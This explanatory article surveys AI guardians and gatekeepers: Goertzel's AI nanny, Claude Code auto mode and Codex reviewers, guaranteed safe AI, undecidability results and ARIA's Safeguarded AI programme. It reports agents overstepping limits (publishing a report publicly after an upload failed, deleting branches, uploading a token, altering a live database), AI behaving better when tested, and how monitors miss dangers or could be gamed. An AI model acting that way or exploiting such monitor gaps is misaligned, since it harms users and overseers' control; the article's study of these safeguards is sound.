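# AI systems that guard against other AI systems: proposals since 2022

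## What an AI guardian is, and the two main objections to it

A guardian AI is an AI system meant to prevent harm by other AI systems. In 2011 the idea meant one machine, somewhat smarter than people, that would police technology across the planet until humanity was ready for something stronger. Since 2022 researchers, companies and governments have proposed much smaller guardians, and some already run inside everyday programming tools.

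An incident at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows the basic setup of an AI guardian. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A second AI system examined that command before it ran and blocked it, and the software then asked the user how to proceed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists this as one of three incidents within the company that the check, called auto mode, stopped.

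Claude in that story is an agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions such as running code or using websites. The check is a guardrail, which can block an agent's proposed action before it is carried out. A guardrail need not involve AI (a fixed rule against deleting files would count), but this one is also a guardian AI because another language model decides whether to block the action.

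Non-agentic AI answers questions or makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own, as when a model estimates the chance that a molecule is toxic. Some recent proposals call for a non-agentic guardian, on the grounds that a system without goals cannot pursue them at people's expense. An agent at the capability frontier, the level of the strongest AI models at a given time, may find harmful actions that a much less capable guardian fails to recognise.

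Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check on a coding agent's actions. Routine steps, such as reading files or editing code inside the project, go ahead without review. Riskier ones, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a language model that decides only whether to block them. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's justifications for them, because Anthropic did not want the agent to talk its way past the check. A quick first pass errs toward blocking, and a slower second pass reasons about whatever the first flagged. In a test on 52 dangerous actions from employees' real sessions, the check let through about nine (17%), though the test was too small to estimate the rate precisely. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it.

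Until recently, a person did this job. But users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, approve 97% of the requests they see, and Anthropic suspects that many of them click without reading. The figure alone is weak evidence of this, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its programming agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate reviewer agent that takes the user's place when Codex asks to leave its sandbox, the closed-off part of the computer where it works. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer receives the planned action with some recent context and can approve low-risk actions by itself. Vaughan (2026), in the developer guide *Codex CLI Guardian Approval*, gave the option that switches the reviewer on as "guardian_subagent".

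### Goertzel's AI nanny

Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher who founded the company SingularityNET, imagined a far more powerful guardian in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). It would be perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and command of a huge force of robots. Its builders would fix its goals in advance and give it a strong inhibition against changing them or quickly raising its own intelligence. It would prevent the development of threatening technologies, and within 200 years it would hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI. It was meant to delay the Singularity, the hypothetical point when AI improves itself so fast that people can no longer predict or steer the result. His journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) allowed for a nanny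 that delays the Singularity until humanity understands it better, and also for one that prevents it permanently.

Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technology, and that as it advances, small groups can do more damage with less money and skill while human institutions become less able to watch them. He also thought a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable even if it worked. He therefore proposed a temporary protector, an AI "nanny". He thought it would be much easier to build than the "Friendly AI" of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which would have to keep its good intentions through unlimited self-improvement. The nanny would never rewrite itself on that scale, so its builders could skip this problem, the hardest one.

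Vladimir Nesov disputed that last step. Commenting in the forum thread under Althaus (2011), *LINK*, he wrote that a nanny seemed even harder than Friendly AI, because it faces similar difficulties and its builders must also get one very specific job right. He added that the idea was loose enough for many AI projects to use it as cover without changing anything they did. Goertzel's argument answers only part of this, because a bar on self-modification may keep goals stable without making them the right goals, and he conceded that specifying them was "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". In Shapira's *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira*, a debate from 2026, Goertzel sounded closer to his critics. He doubted that anyone could keep a super AI within fixed limits, since somebody would eventually connect it to something else and the combination would grow, and he saw "bizarre failure modes"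 in permanently fixing one group's present values. He was not discussing the nanny there, but its safety was supposed to come from fixed goals and a cap on growth.

### Concentration of power

The first objection is that whoever controls a guardian gains decisive power over everyone else, so critics ask who controls it and who can remove it.

Goertzel gave the clearest example himself. If the nanny's builders secretly included an override that made it obey only them, they would rule the world with its surveillance and robots. He replied that people who suspected an override would probably capture and torture the builders for it, which gives the builders a reason not to include one. He added that an open, international, democratic project would make a secret override less likely. The first reply fails in the most important case, when nobody suspects the override until its owners use it. The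 second is better, but Goertzel also thought the nanny might arrive through "a proactive assertion of power by some particular party" without anyone else's permission.

Without an override, no group owns the nanny, but no group can correct it either, so an early error can become permanent. Goertzel considered what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw shortly after launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake. His entire answer was "Oops." An off switch would allow corrections, but it would give power to whoever holds it. Goertzel compared the nanny to government, which he also considered odious and necessary, but his design gives people no way to dismiss the nanny as voters in a democracy can dismiss a government.

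He had a stronger case against the fear that the machine itself would become a tyrant. He argued that power corrupts because of human psychology, and that a system with fixed goals has no obvious reason to become greedy. That may be true, but power could still corrupt the people who build the system and choose its goals.

### Mission creep

The mission creep objection is that a guardian's role could grow beyond the harm that justified it, until "prevent catastrophe" becomes general rule. A guardian that must prevent dangerous AI has grounds to watch everyone who might build it, and then everyone who might help them, and its original instruction sets no limit on whom it may watch.

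Attempts to make the AI nanny safer show how easily a proposed guardian's remit can grow beyond the danger that justified it. Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* starts from a single danger, self-improving superintelligence that nobody knows how to make safe. He objects that Goertzel's nanny is itself superintelligent and hard to control, and he looks for the simplest AI that could do the work. He proposes "a global surveillance state powered by a Narrow AI, or AI Police". In a related proposal, *First human upload as AI Nanny*, the guardian is a digital copy of a human mind. It serves as the operating system for most computers and stops potential terrorists and "bad actors" in advance, and it could also control robots and speed up medical research. Turchin made the guardian less intelligent without narrowing its remit, and none of these extra duties follows from the danger of superintelligence.

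Goertzel's nanny had the same problem from the start. Besides protection, its goals included helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of food, housing and computers. It also had a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals, so the broader those goals are, the more technologies it may prevent.

The worry about mission creep has persisted since the nanny proposal. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, discusses a suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI systems might one day decide how to distribute resources to people. Amodei offered it as one possibility and stressed his uncertainty. The essayist writes that an "AI parent" of this sort looks "rather close to a benevolent dictator". Amodei was describing an economy, not a guardian, but people who raise the mission-creep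 objection expect a guardian to end up in a similar role.

### Four questions for any guardian

Both objections are easy to press against a machine that runs the world. They are harder to apply to a feature in a programming tool, and four questions help, whatever the size of the proposal:

1. How many guardians are there?
2. Who can switch them off?
3. Who sets their scope?
4. What ends their mandate?

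The nanny does badly on all of these criteria. There is only one nanny, and its mandate against threatening technologies would presumably rule out a rival. Nobody can switch it off, unless the builders kept a secret override. The closest thing to a human veto is its strong inhibition against acts that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them beforehand, but the nanny itself judges what the majority would think. Its builders set its scope once, and after that the nanny interprets it, with an instruction to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals. The mandate lasts 200 years, a figure Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary. If humanity solved its problems after 20 years, it would have to wait out the other 180. If humanity had solved nothing by the end, he said, one obvious possibility was to launch the nanny again.

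Anthropic's auto mode does much better, though not perfectly. Its checks run separately for each session, and competing companies run their own. A user can leave the mode with a keystroke, and an administrator can disable it for a whole organisation. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, decisions go back to the human. It does less well on scope. Anthropic writes one fixed template for everybody, within which users can adjust the trusted places, block rules and exceptions. The company has since added explicit rules on where sensitive data may go. In August 2026 it made the check the default for Claude Code on most of its subscription plans, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps on three of those plans.

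The harm is still an agent doing something its user did not want, so this growth is not strictly mission creep. But it does mean that a growing number of agents have their actions checked using one company's template.

### What changed after 2022

When Goertzel wrote, the dangerous AI was hypothetical, and his guardian had to be able to counter any AI that someone might invent. Guardians had a more definite job once language models could work as agents. Anthropic keeps a log of its own agents' misbehaviour. One agent deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted changes to a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning the model took initiative that the user never intended.

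An AI guardian can stop an agent from wrecking a database without ruling the planet. Most proposals since 2022 make the guardian a component of a larger system or a service that others can use, or give the job to a coalition. Guaranteed safe AI would put a gatekeeper in front of an agent, and the gatekeeper would allow an action only with a proof or a quantified bound that the action complies with a precise specification of what is unacceptable. ARIA, a British government research agency, launched its Safeguarded AI programme to turn that idea into working tools. Another proposal requires no proof and blocks an action when a cautious estimate of its harm is too high. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that could act as a guardrail for agents.

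AI monitors such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's already review agents as they work. Project Glasswing gives defenders frontier models first, so that they can repair software before attackers have equally strong tools. Some authors want an alliance of democracies to hold the lead in AI capabilities, and others would give that task to a network of public laboratories. Supporters of distributed defence reject a single guardian and would rather strengthen many defenders.

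## The gatekeeper in guaranteed safe AI

Claude Code's guardrail relies on a language model's judgement, whereas a gatekeeper requires a proof or a quantified bound before it allows an action. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named this family of ideas and gave it its general form. The lead author, David Dalrymple, works at ARIA, the agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme.

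Dalrymple and colleagues begin with the limits of testing. Testers can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this situation with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

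### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative guarantee about its behaviour, which three components produce together:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the agent's surroundings respond to its actions.
- The safety specification states mathematically which of the resulting effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks the agent, or a single proposed action, against the specification, using the world model, and issues a certificate that outsiders can audit.

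Under the definition, the specification should also reflect levels of risk that society has chosen, ideally by collective deliberation. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it simplifies, it should overstate what could happen.

An appendix puts this in symbols. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing an action based on everything it has observed and done so far. The world model, m, takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The specification, ψ, gives each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the agent never injures anyone. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if this number is in a permissible range, such as 0.999999 and above.

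The world model returns a set of probability distributions so that it can represent two kinds of uncertainty. In roulette, the outcome is unknown but the odds are known. When the odds are also unknown, as with whether a particular stranger will open an email attachment, economists call it Knightian uncertainty. A model can represent this by listing the possibilities without weighting them, and the verifier then has to check every one.

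### A tank of water

Suppose an AI agent controls a tank whose level x must stay between 0 and 10. At each step the agent chooses an action u, the amount of water to add (or to drain, if u is negative). Rain and leaks also move the level, and the world model allows for a disturbance d of up to 1 either way:

x′ = x + u + d, with d anywhere from −1 to 1

The gatekeeper passes u only if the new level x′ stays between 0 and 10 for every possible d. That requires x + u + 1 ≤ 10 and x + u − 1 ≥ 0, so x + u must lie between 1 and 9.

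At x = 8 the agent proposes u = 2. The worst case is 8 + 2 + 1 = 11, so the gatekeeper blocks the action. It allows u = 1, whose worst case is exactly 10.

Suppose the true disturbance can reach 2 in a storm. The agent adds its one unit with the gatekeeper's approval, and the level can rise to 11, which overflows the tank. The proof is still correct, because it showed only that the level stays within bounds if the disturbance is at most 1.

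Checking only the next step is also not enough. If the level reaches 10, doing nothing risks 11, so the agent must drain at least one unit. If the drain cannot remove that much, the gatekeeper has no safe action to approve, and blocking everything does not help because the rain keeps falling. A gatekeeper therefore has to look further ahead and have a fallback. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller nobody can safely switch off in traffic. They want a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state.

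The specification also doesn't cover where units removed from the tank go. At x = 8 the gatekeeper would pass u = −7, which leaves between 0 and 2 units in the tank, even if the seven removed units went into a neighbour's cellar.

### Grades of strength

Few real problems are as simple as the tank example. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore grade the approaches to each component by how much safety they would provide if someone managed to build them.

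| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, with tests against human-made ones | Natural-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
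| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Logical rules in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI writes in parts and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
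| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | A complete encoding of everything people might want | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, plus a known limit on what a finite run has left uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

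Some of the top grades are aspirations, since nobody knows how to write a level 7 specification and few useful properties hold in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, although their definition also allows guarantees that hold only as computing power grows without limit. One system can mix grades, with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

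Claude Code's auto mode would get roughly level 0 for its world model, level 2 for its specification and level 1 or 2 for its verifier. The tank has a level 3 specification and a level 10 verifier, but it still overflows because its world model is wrong.

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. For more complex environments, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a readable program, which experts would audit. Another approach is to learn a range of possible models from data, which leads to guardrails that use a cautious estimate of harm where no proof is available.

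### Machines that run only proved code

A year earlier, in *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, had proposed building the gatekeeper into hardware. Both later contributed to the guaranteed safe AI paper.

"Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI" (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building with provably compliant systems, meaning hardware, software or social arrangements that provably meet a formal specification. The software version is proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in a 1998 thesis. Each program comes with a mathematical proof that running it will satisfy the specification. Provably compliant hardware would check that proof and refuse to run any program without one. The check would not depend on who wrote the program or what the author intended.

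Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the same check to physical devices through "provable contracts", in which secure hardware tests whether an action meets the rules before the device performs it. They describe a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory synthesise it and releases it from drones. The design software, the chips running it, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any of these steps. Higher-level "meta-contracts" would govern who may change the rules. The scheme needs a global industry standard, and whoever writes it would have a great deal of power.

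Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the powerful systems in guaranteed safe AI to be neural networks, because a language model's inner workings are too messy to verify. Neural networks learn well because training can improve them in small steps, but the two think ordinary software could run what a network learns just as efficiently. An AI could write what it has learned as code, or a second AI could examine the first one's network and extract the algorithm. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that the first option has a serious problem, because turning all of its own knowledge into code may take artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as people at most tasks. Some researchers think that would be too late.

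Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable AGI in their paper's subtitle. Their argument for "only" rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. Since computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro reason that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. But this shows only that a proof exists for a safe system. The proof could be far too long for anyone to find or write down, so a system without a known proof may still be safe. A proof also covers only what the axioms describe, and in the tank example the axioms left out the storm.

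### Why an untrusted AI may write the proof

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program can check a proof by confirming that each step obeys the rules, but to find one it has to search among candidates whose number grows exponentially with the length of the proof. The checker for MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, is only 300 lines of code, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

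Finding a proof can take far more computation than checking one, even when the proof is short. If a proof were a string of 40 binary symbols, there would be about 1.1 trillion candidates to search, while the checker would read only one. Splitting the problem into two independent halves of 20 symbols would cut the search to about 2 million candidates. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will get good at this kind of decomposition, which programmers already use to reason about large programs. By 2022, a system from Meta could prove 82.6% of MetaMath's theorems, up from 56.5% for an OpenAI system two years earlier.

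An untrusted AI can write the proof, because the checker rejects the proof if the AI makes a mistake or tries to cheat. Tegmark and Omohundro let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people then need to understand only the checker's few hundred lines, not the system or the proof. The checker needs no intelligence, so the AI is useful earlier, in searching for proofs and drafting models.

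People still have to trust the checker, the hardware it runs on, the world model and the specification. At level 8, an agent trying to cause a flood cannot get u = 2 past the gatekeeper, but it can get u = −7 past it with a valid proof. A hostile agent would therefore do best to look for harms that the specification fails to exclude. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of a similar problem, which they call Goodhart's law. A proxy for harm that works well in ordinary cases can stop matching real harm once a capable system optimises against it.

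### No guardrail can be right about every program

Some objections are mathematical. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that no such number exists, is true. Nobody has proved the conjecture, so no gatekeeper today can certify the program. Running it for a while would not settle the question, because people have already checked the even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding a counterexample.

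The general result goes back to Alan Turing, who proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Given any program M, we can build a new program that runs M and then does something dangerous. The new program is dangerous exactly when M stops. If a guardrail could judge every program correctly, we could use it to determine whether any program stops, which is impossible. Rice's theorem extends this to every property of what a program does, except those that all programs have or none have.

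*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to AI agents that write and run code. It counts a program as dangerous if it behaves identically to some known dangerous program. There are infinitely many such programs, since anyone can add instructions that never run, so a finite blacklist always misses some. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is dangerous in this sense, so no algorithmic guardrail can block all of these programs and only these. A list of approved tools has the same problem if it includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, because a dangerous program can then be passed to the interpreter as data. Coding agents commonly have access to an interpreter.

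Franco and Gershenson show that when an agent's context, stored values and running time are limited, as they are on real computers, safety becomes decidable but stays intractable in general. Pérez-Acle gets a similar result for a program with a time limit of T steps. The program can get the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and then do the opposite, so a gatekeeper that answers early enough for the program to do this will be wrong. An always-correct gatekeeper must therefore spend about as long on some programs as it would take to run them in a sandbox.

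### What it costs to refuse safe actions

The reply is that a gatekeeper can err only by blocking safe programs. The theorems rule out a gatekeeper that blocks every dangerous program and allows every safe one, but a gatekeeper can still block any program it can't prove safe. One that blocked everything would be safe but useless. Franco and Gershenson's title is therefore too strong if "verified" means showing that some particular agent is safe.

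Pérez-Acle describes exactly when such a gatekeeper is possible. O is the set of programs the gatekeeper must admit, A the set it does admit, and P the set of all permitted programs. The gatekeeper does its job if O ⊆ A ⊆ P, meaning that it admits everything it must and nothing forbidden. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this if and only if some decidable set lies between O and P. One existing system of this sort is the eBPF verifier, which checks small extension programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel. It admits only those it can prove safe and rejects the rest.

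The theorems do not help hostile programs get past a gatekeeper like this. A program might search for its own certificate and perform the forbidden action if it finds one. A gatekeeper that never certifies an unsafe program will never certify this one, so the program never performs the action. The program is therefore harmless, but the gatekeeper still refuses it. Its hostile author loses nothing by the refusal, but people with useful, safe programs do lose when they cannot find a proof.

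It is unclear how often a gatekeeper would reject something safe. Pérez-Acle applied the crudest check, which admits a machine only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it, to every possible machine of a very small size. The check admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. The equivalent check for a rule about keeping a secret admitted 35.3% and 10.9%, respectively. An exact check is possible for machines this small, so the crude method caused these rejections, not the theorems. Better methods certified 98.2% of 483,641 short programs as safe without an error. But none of these toy programs resembles the work of an AI agent, and the crude check's decline with size is a bad sign if no better method scales.

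There may also be a limit that better methods cannot remove. Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* proves that, under strict definitions of each term, no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. Accuracy means that the system never makes a false claim, though it may abstain, and trust is the assumption that it is accurate. The program that searches for its own certificate illustrates the problem, because anyone who trusts the gatekeeper can see that the program is safe, but the gatekeeper cannot certify it.

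Too many refusals would also hurt a gatekeeper commercially. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave Dalrymple and colleagues feedback, favours using AI to write formally verified software. But in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argued that such software cannot replace work on AI safety, and that offering it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

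Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Engineers formally verified the design of the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021, but their proof covered only the computer's internal logic, not the landing or even a short circuit in the computer. Roughly half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk in these missions to software.

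Dickson mainly criticises a DNA example in the guaranteed safe AI paper, in which an AI verifies that the risk of harm from a given sequence stays below a set bound. He says that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a human body over years. In 2022 the most advanced simulation of a cell covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately minimal cell. The simulation would also need detailed measurements of a body to start from, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole brain, takes up 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds made the same complaint, saying that proposals of this kind would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

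Goertzel, who proposed the AI nanny, also had doubts about provable safety. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes his remark that a proof based on current physics "might go out the window when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues convincingly reply that current theories are accurate within well-understood domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay inside them. But they concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells.

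They begin their reply to the wider objection by proposing to build uncertainty into the model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that guarantees a probability of about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. Somebody also has to supply ε. For the tank, that requires knowing how often storms come, which no proof can establish.

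They also argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do this, people should be able to build an accurate enough world model. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to predict how only one plan will turn out, while a gatekeeper's model has to cover every plan an agent might propose. The attacker's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit.

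Proponents' best reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and with a world model those assumptions are at least written down where a regulator can dispute them. That is an advantage over testing, but a more modest claim than "guaranteed" suggests.

People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to an AGI. Instead, the world model could list a range of things each person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier would check them all, as it does with the tank's disturbance. But the wider the range, the more actions the gatekeeper refuses. If the disturbance can be as large as D, the gatekeeper passes only actions that put x + u between D and 10 − D. At D = 2, the agent may not add any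 water when the tank is at level 8, and above D = 5 no action passes at all. Somebody who reads an email can do almost anything afterwards, so a gatekeeper that had to prove that no email ever leads to harm would probably block them all.

Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the system as it runs and hand control to the backup if events contradict the model. If the tank's level jumps by 1.5 more than the agent added, the model is wrong, and the backup can start draining while there is still room. This works when the first errors are small, but with an engineered virus, the first sign that the model was wrong might be an outbreak.

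A narrower specification avoids much of the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues list some easier targets, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in certain places or that their owners can shut down remotely. These rules don't involve people's reactions. They still depend on physics to some extent, because attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the underlying hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, though they accept that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any device.

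Dickson adds that buyers have no simple way to confirm that their machine matches the one in the proof, with no faulty part or hidden back door, so these guarantees would also need physical inspections. The list of easier targets also includes a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This requires a list of pathogens and a trustworthy machine, far less than the knowledge of biology needed to prove that an unfamiliar sequence is harmless.

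## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, 2024 to 2026

Britain has publicly funded an attempt to build a gatekeeper, which within two years has moved towards narrow targets such as software that attackers provably cannot break into. The plan behind it predates the guaranteed safe AI paper. In December 2022 Dalrymple, who writes online as "davidad", published *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers.

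Dalrymple wanted to end what he called the acute risk period, the years in which anyone who builds a powerful AI with the wrong goals could cause human extinction. Under his plan, people and AI systems would write a formal model of the world together and agree on the outcomes to rule out. They would then train a powerful AI inside the model, verify its behaviour there, and let it act in the real world for a limited time. He conjectured that a modest set of constraints, each of which people could understand, might be enough to keep humanity safe, without anyone having to write down everything that people value. Like Goertzel's nanny, the plan would use a powerful AI against the danger from other AI systems, but it relies on proof rather than fixed goals.

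### The thesis of 2024

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research that it thinks is unlikely to happen without its funding. It made Dalrymple a programme director and backed Safeguarded AI with £59m. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed using frontier models for much of the work of building the gatekeeper. Some would help experts write the world model and the specification, and others would search for proofs, which a formally verified program would check. A training process would also adapt a powerful model into an agent whose neural network is easier to verify.

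Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas and aimed each at a common reason for thinking the project hopeless.

| Area | The objection | The planned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | A tool with which experts who are not mathematicians can write models and specifications, plus a proof checker |
| Machine learning | An AI that provably meets its specification could not compete economically | A controller, trained and tested in simulation, that beats uncertified rivals and has a proven bound on its risk |
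| Applications | Nobody would use such a system even if it worked | An organisation that runs one in actual production |

The candidates for the last area included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and sharing out radio capacity in 5G phone networks. Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in at least one such field where full adoption of the system would be worth billions of pounds.

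### The hope that states would agree

A gatekeeper on one power grid protects only that grid. To end the acute risk period, states would have to commit to using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, and each would worry that a rival might skip the guarantees and get ahead. A £59m programme could not solve this coordination problem by building technology, so Dalrymple aimed to change what governments believed was possible.

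He modelled the choice as a game whose outcome depends on two variables: how many years of research it would take before safeguarded AI could defend humanity against rogue AI, and how much money safeguarded AI would make in the meantime, as a share of what unconstrained AI would make. If the research takes too long and safeguarded AI makes too little, no state wants an agreement. If these conditions improve somewhat, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would gain from an agreement but each would gain more by breaking it. If they improve further, it becomes a stag hunt, in which each state does best by keeping to the agreement as long as the others do.

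Dalrymple put the current perception at 30 years and 3%, at which no state wants an agreement, and the reality at 10 years and 20%. In his model, a successful programme would shift the perception to 13 years and 6%, which makes the game a stag hunt. He chose these figures as inputs to a simplified model, so they illustrate his hope but aren't evidence for it. A stag hunt also has a second stable outcome, in which nobody cooperates because nobody expects the others to, so even complete success would have made an agreement rational but would not by itself have brought one about.

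### The change of course

The machine-learning area was the most sensitive part of the plan, because whoever ran it would learn how to turn frontier models into agents with guarantees. ARIA (2025) offered up to five teams a total of £1m to prepare bids. One organisation would then receive £18m and host the whole research agenda. Dalrymple did not intend to publish much of this research by default. ARIA required the winner to have world-class cybersecurity and a diverse board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about its AI served humanity.

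ARIA never made the award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple recalled telling colleagues shortly before the deadline that he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately, the chief executive agreed, and they cancelled it. Dalrymple explained that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought many of the skills he had planned to fund would soon emerge without that funding.

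Evidence from software supports his argument. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, off-the-shelf language models wrote code with a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. But Galois, a company that specialises in formal verification, considers the early benchmarks inadequate because they rely on toy examples and ignore the complications of real software engineering. Galois has an interest in saying so, because it is building a rival benchmark, Metron, with ARIA's money. The argument is weaker for the rest of the cancelled area. AI companies have commercial reasons to train models that write correct code, but it is less clear that any of them would train a power-grid controller to be easy to verify.

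Dalrymple later became the programme's technical adviser. Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before its launch, succeeded him as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis (May 2026), she added that international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely to arrive in time, a reason Dalrymple had not mentioned in the interview. The programme would therefore now try to improve "societal resilience", society's ability to withstand attacks and failures. She moved the £18m into the scaffolding area, now called Tooling.

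ARIA changed the programme's applications for a related reason. It had wanted to show companies a safer way of offering powerful models than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that events have disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk models openly available. A gatekeeper does little good if an attacker can get the same model without one. ARIA therefore dropped the planned second round of funding for physical systems such as energy networks, let the existing projects finish, and made cybersecurity its first priority.

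The gatekeeper of 2024 could make the world safe only if all the states with powerful AI agreed to use it. The revised programme is building defences that work without such an agreement. A verified firewall protects the network behind it even if no other country has one, and anyone may use an open-source toolkit. These defences give ARIA no power over other people's AI, so there is much less to fear from whoever runs the programme. The new plan would leave a dangerous agent with fewer systems it could break into, but it would not stop anyone from launching one.

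Dalrymple hopes AI companies will use the toolkit to train their next models, because a proof checker requires correctness in every case and is harder to cheat than a set of tests. He calls this a win-win. It would make models better at writing safe software, but another drawback of open release is that it would give new training material to the companies whose speed had just upset his plan.

### Proofs that are hard to find and cheap to check

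The toolkit is meant for large numbers of AI agents working at once. Ammann divides the work into theory, infrastructure, interaction with people, and integration with society. The theorists are looking for one mathematical language that can express many existing kinds of model, including differential equations, random processes and electronic circuits. Ammann compares it to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind the database language SQL.

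The infrastructure is a store for programs, specifications and proofs. *ARIA*, a 2025 notice from Innovate UK Business Connect, advertised £14.2m for the store and the tools for human users together. An agent adding a theorem would have to supply a proof, and the store would accept only what passes the check. Each agent would work on its own copy, so thousands could try different approaches without waiting for one another, and the store would keep failed attempts as well as successful ones.

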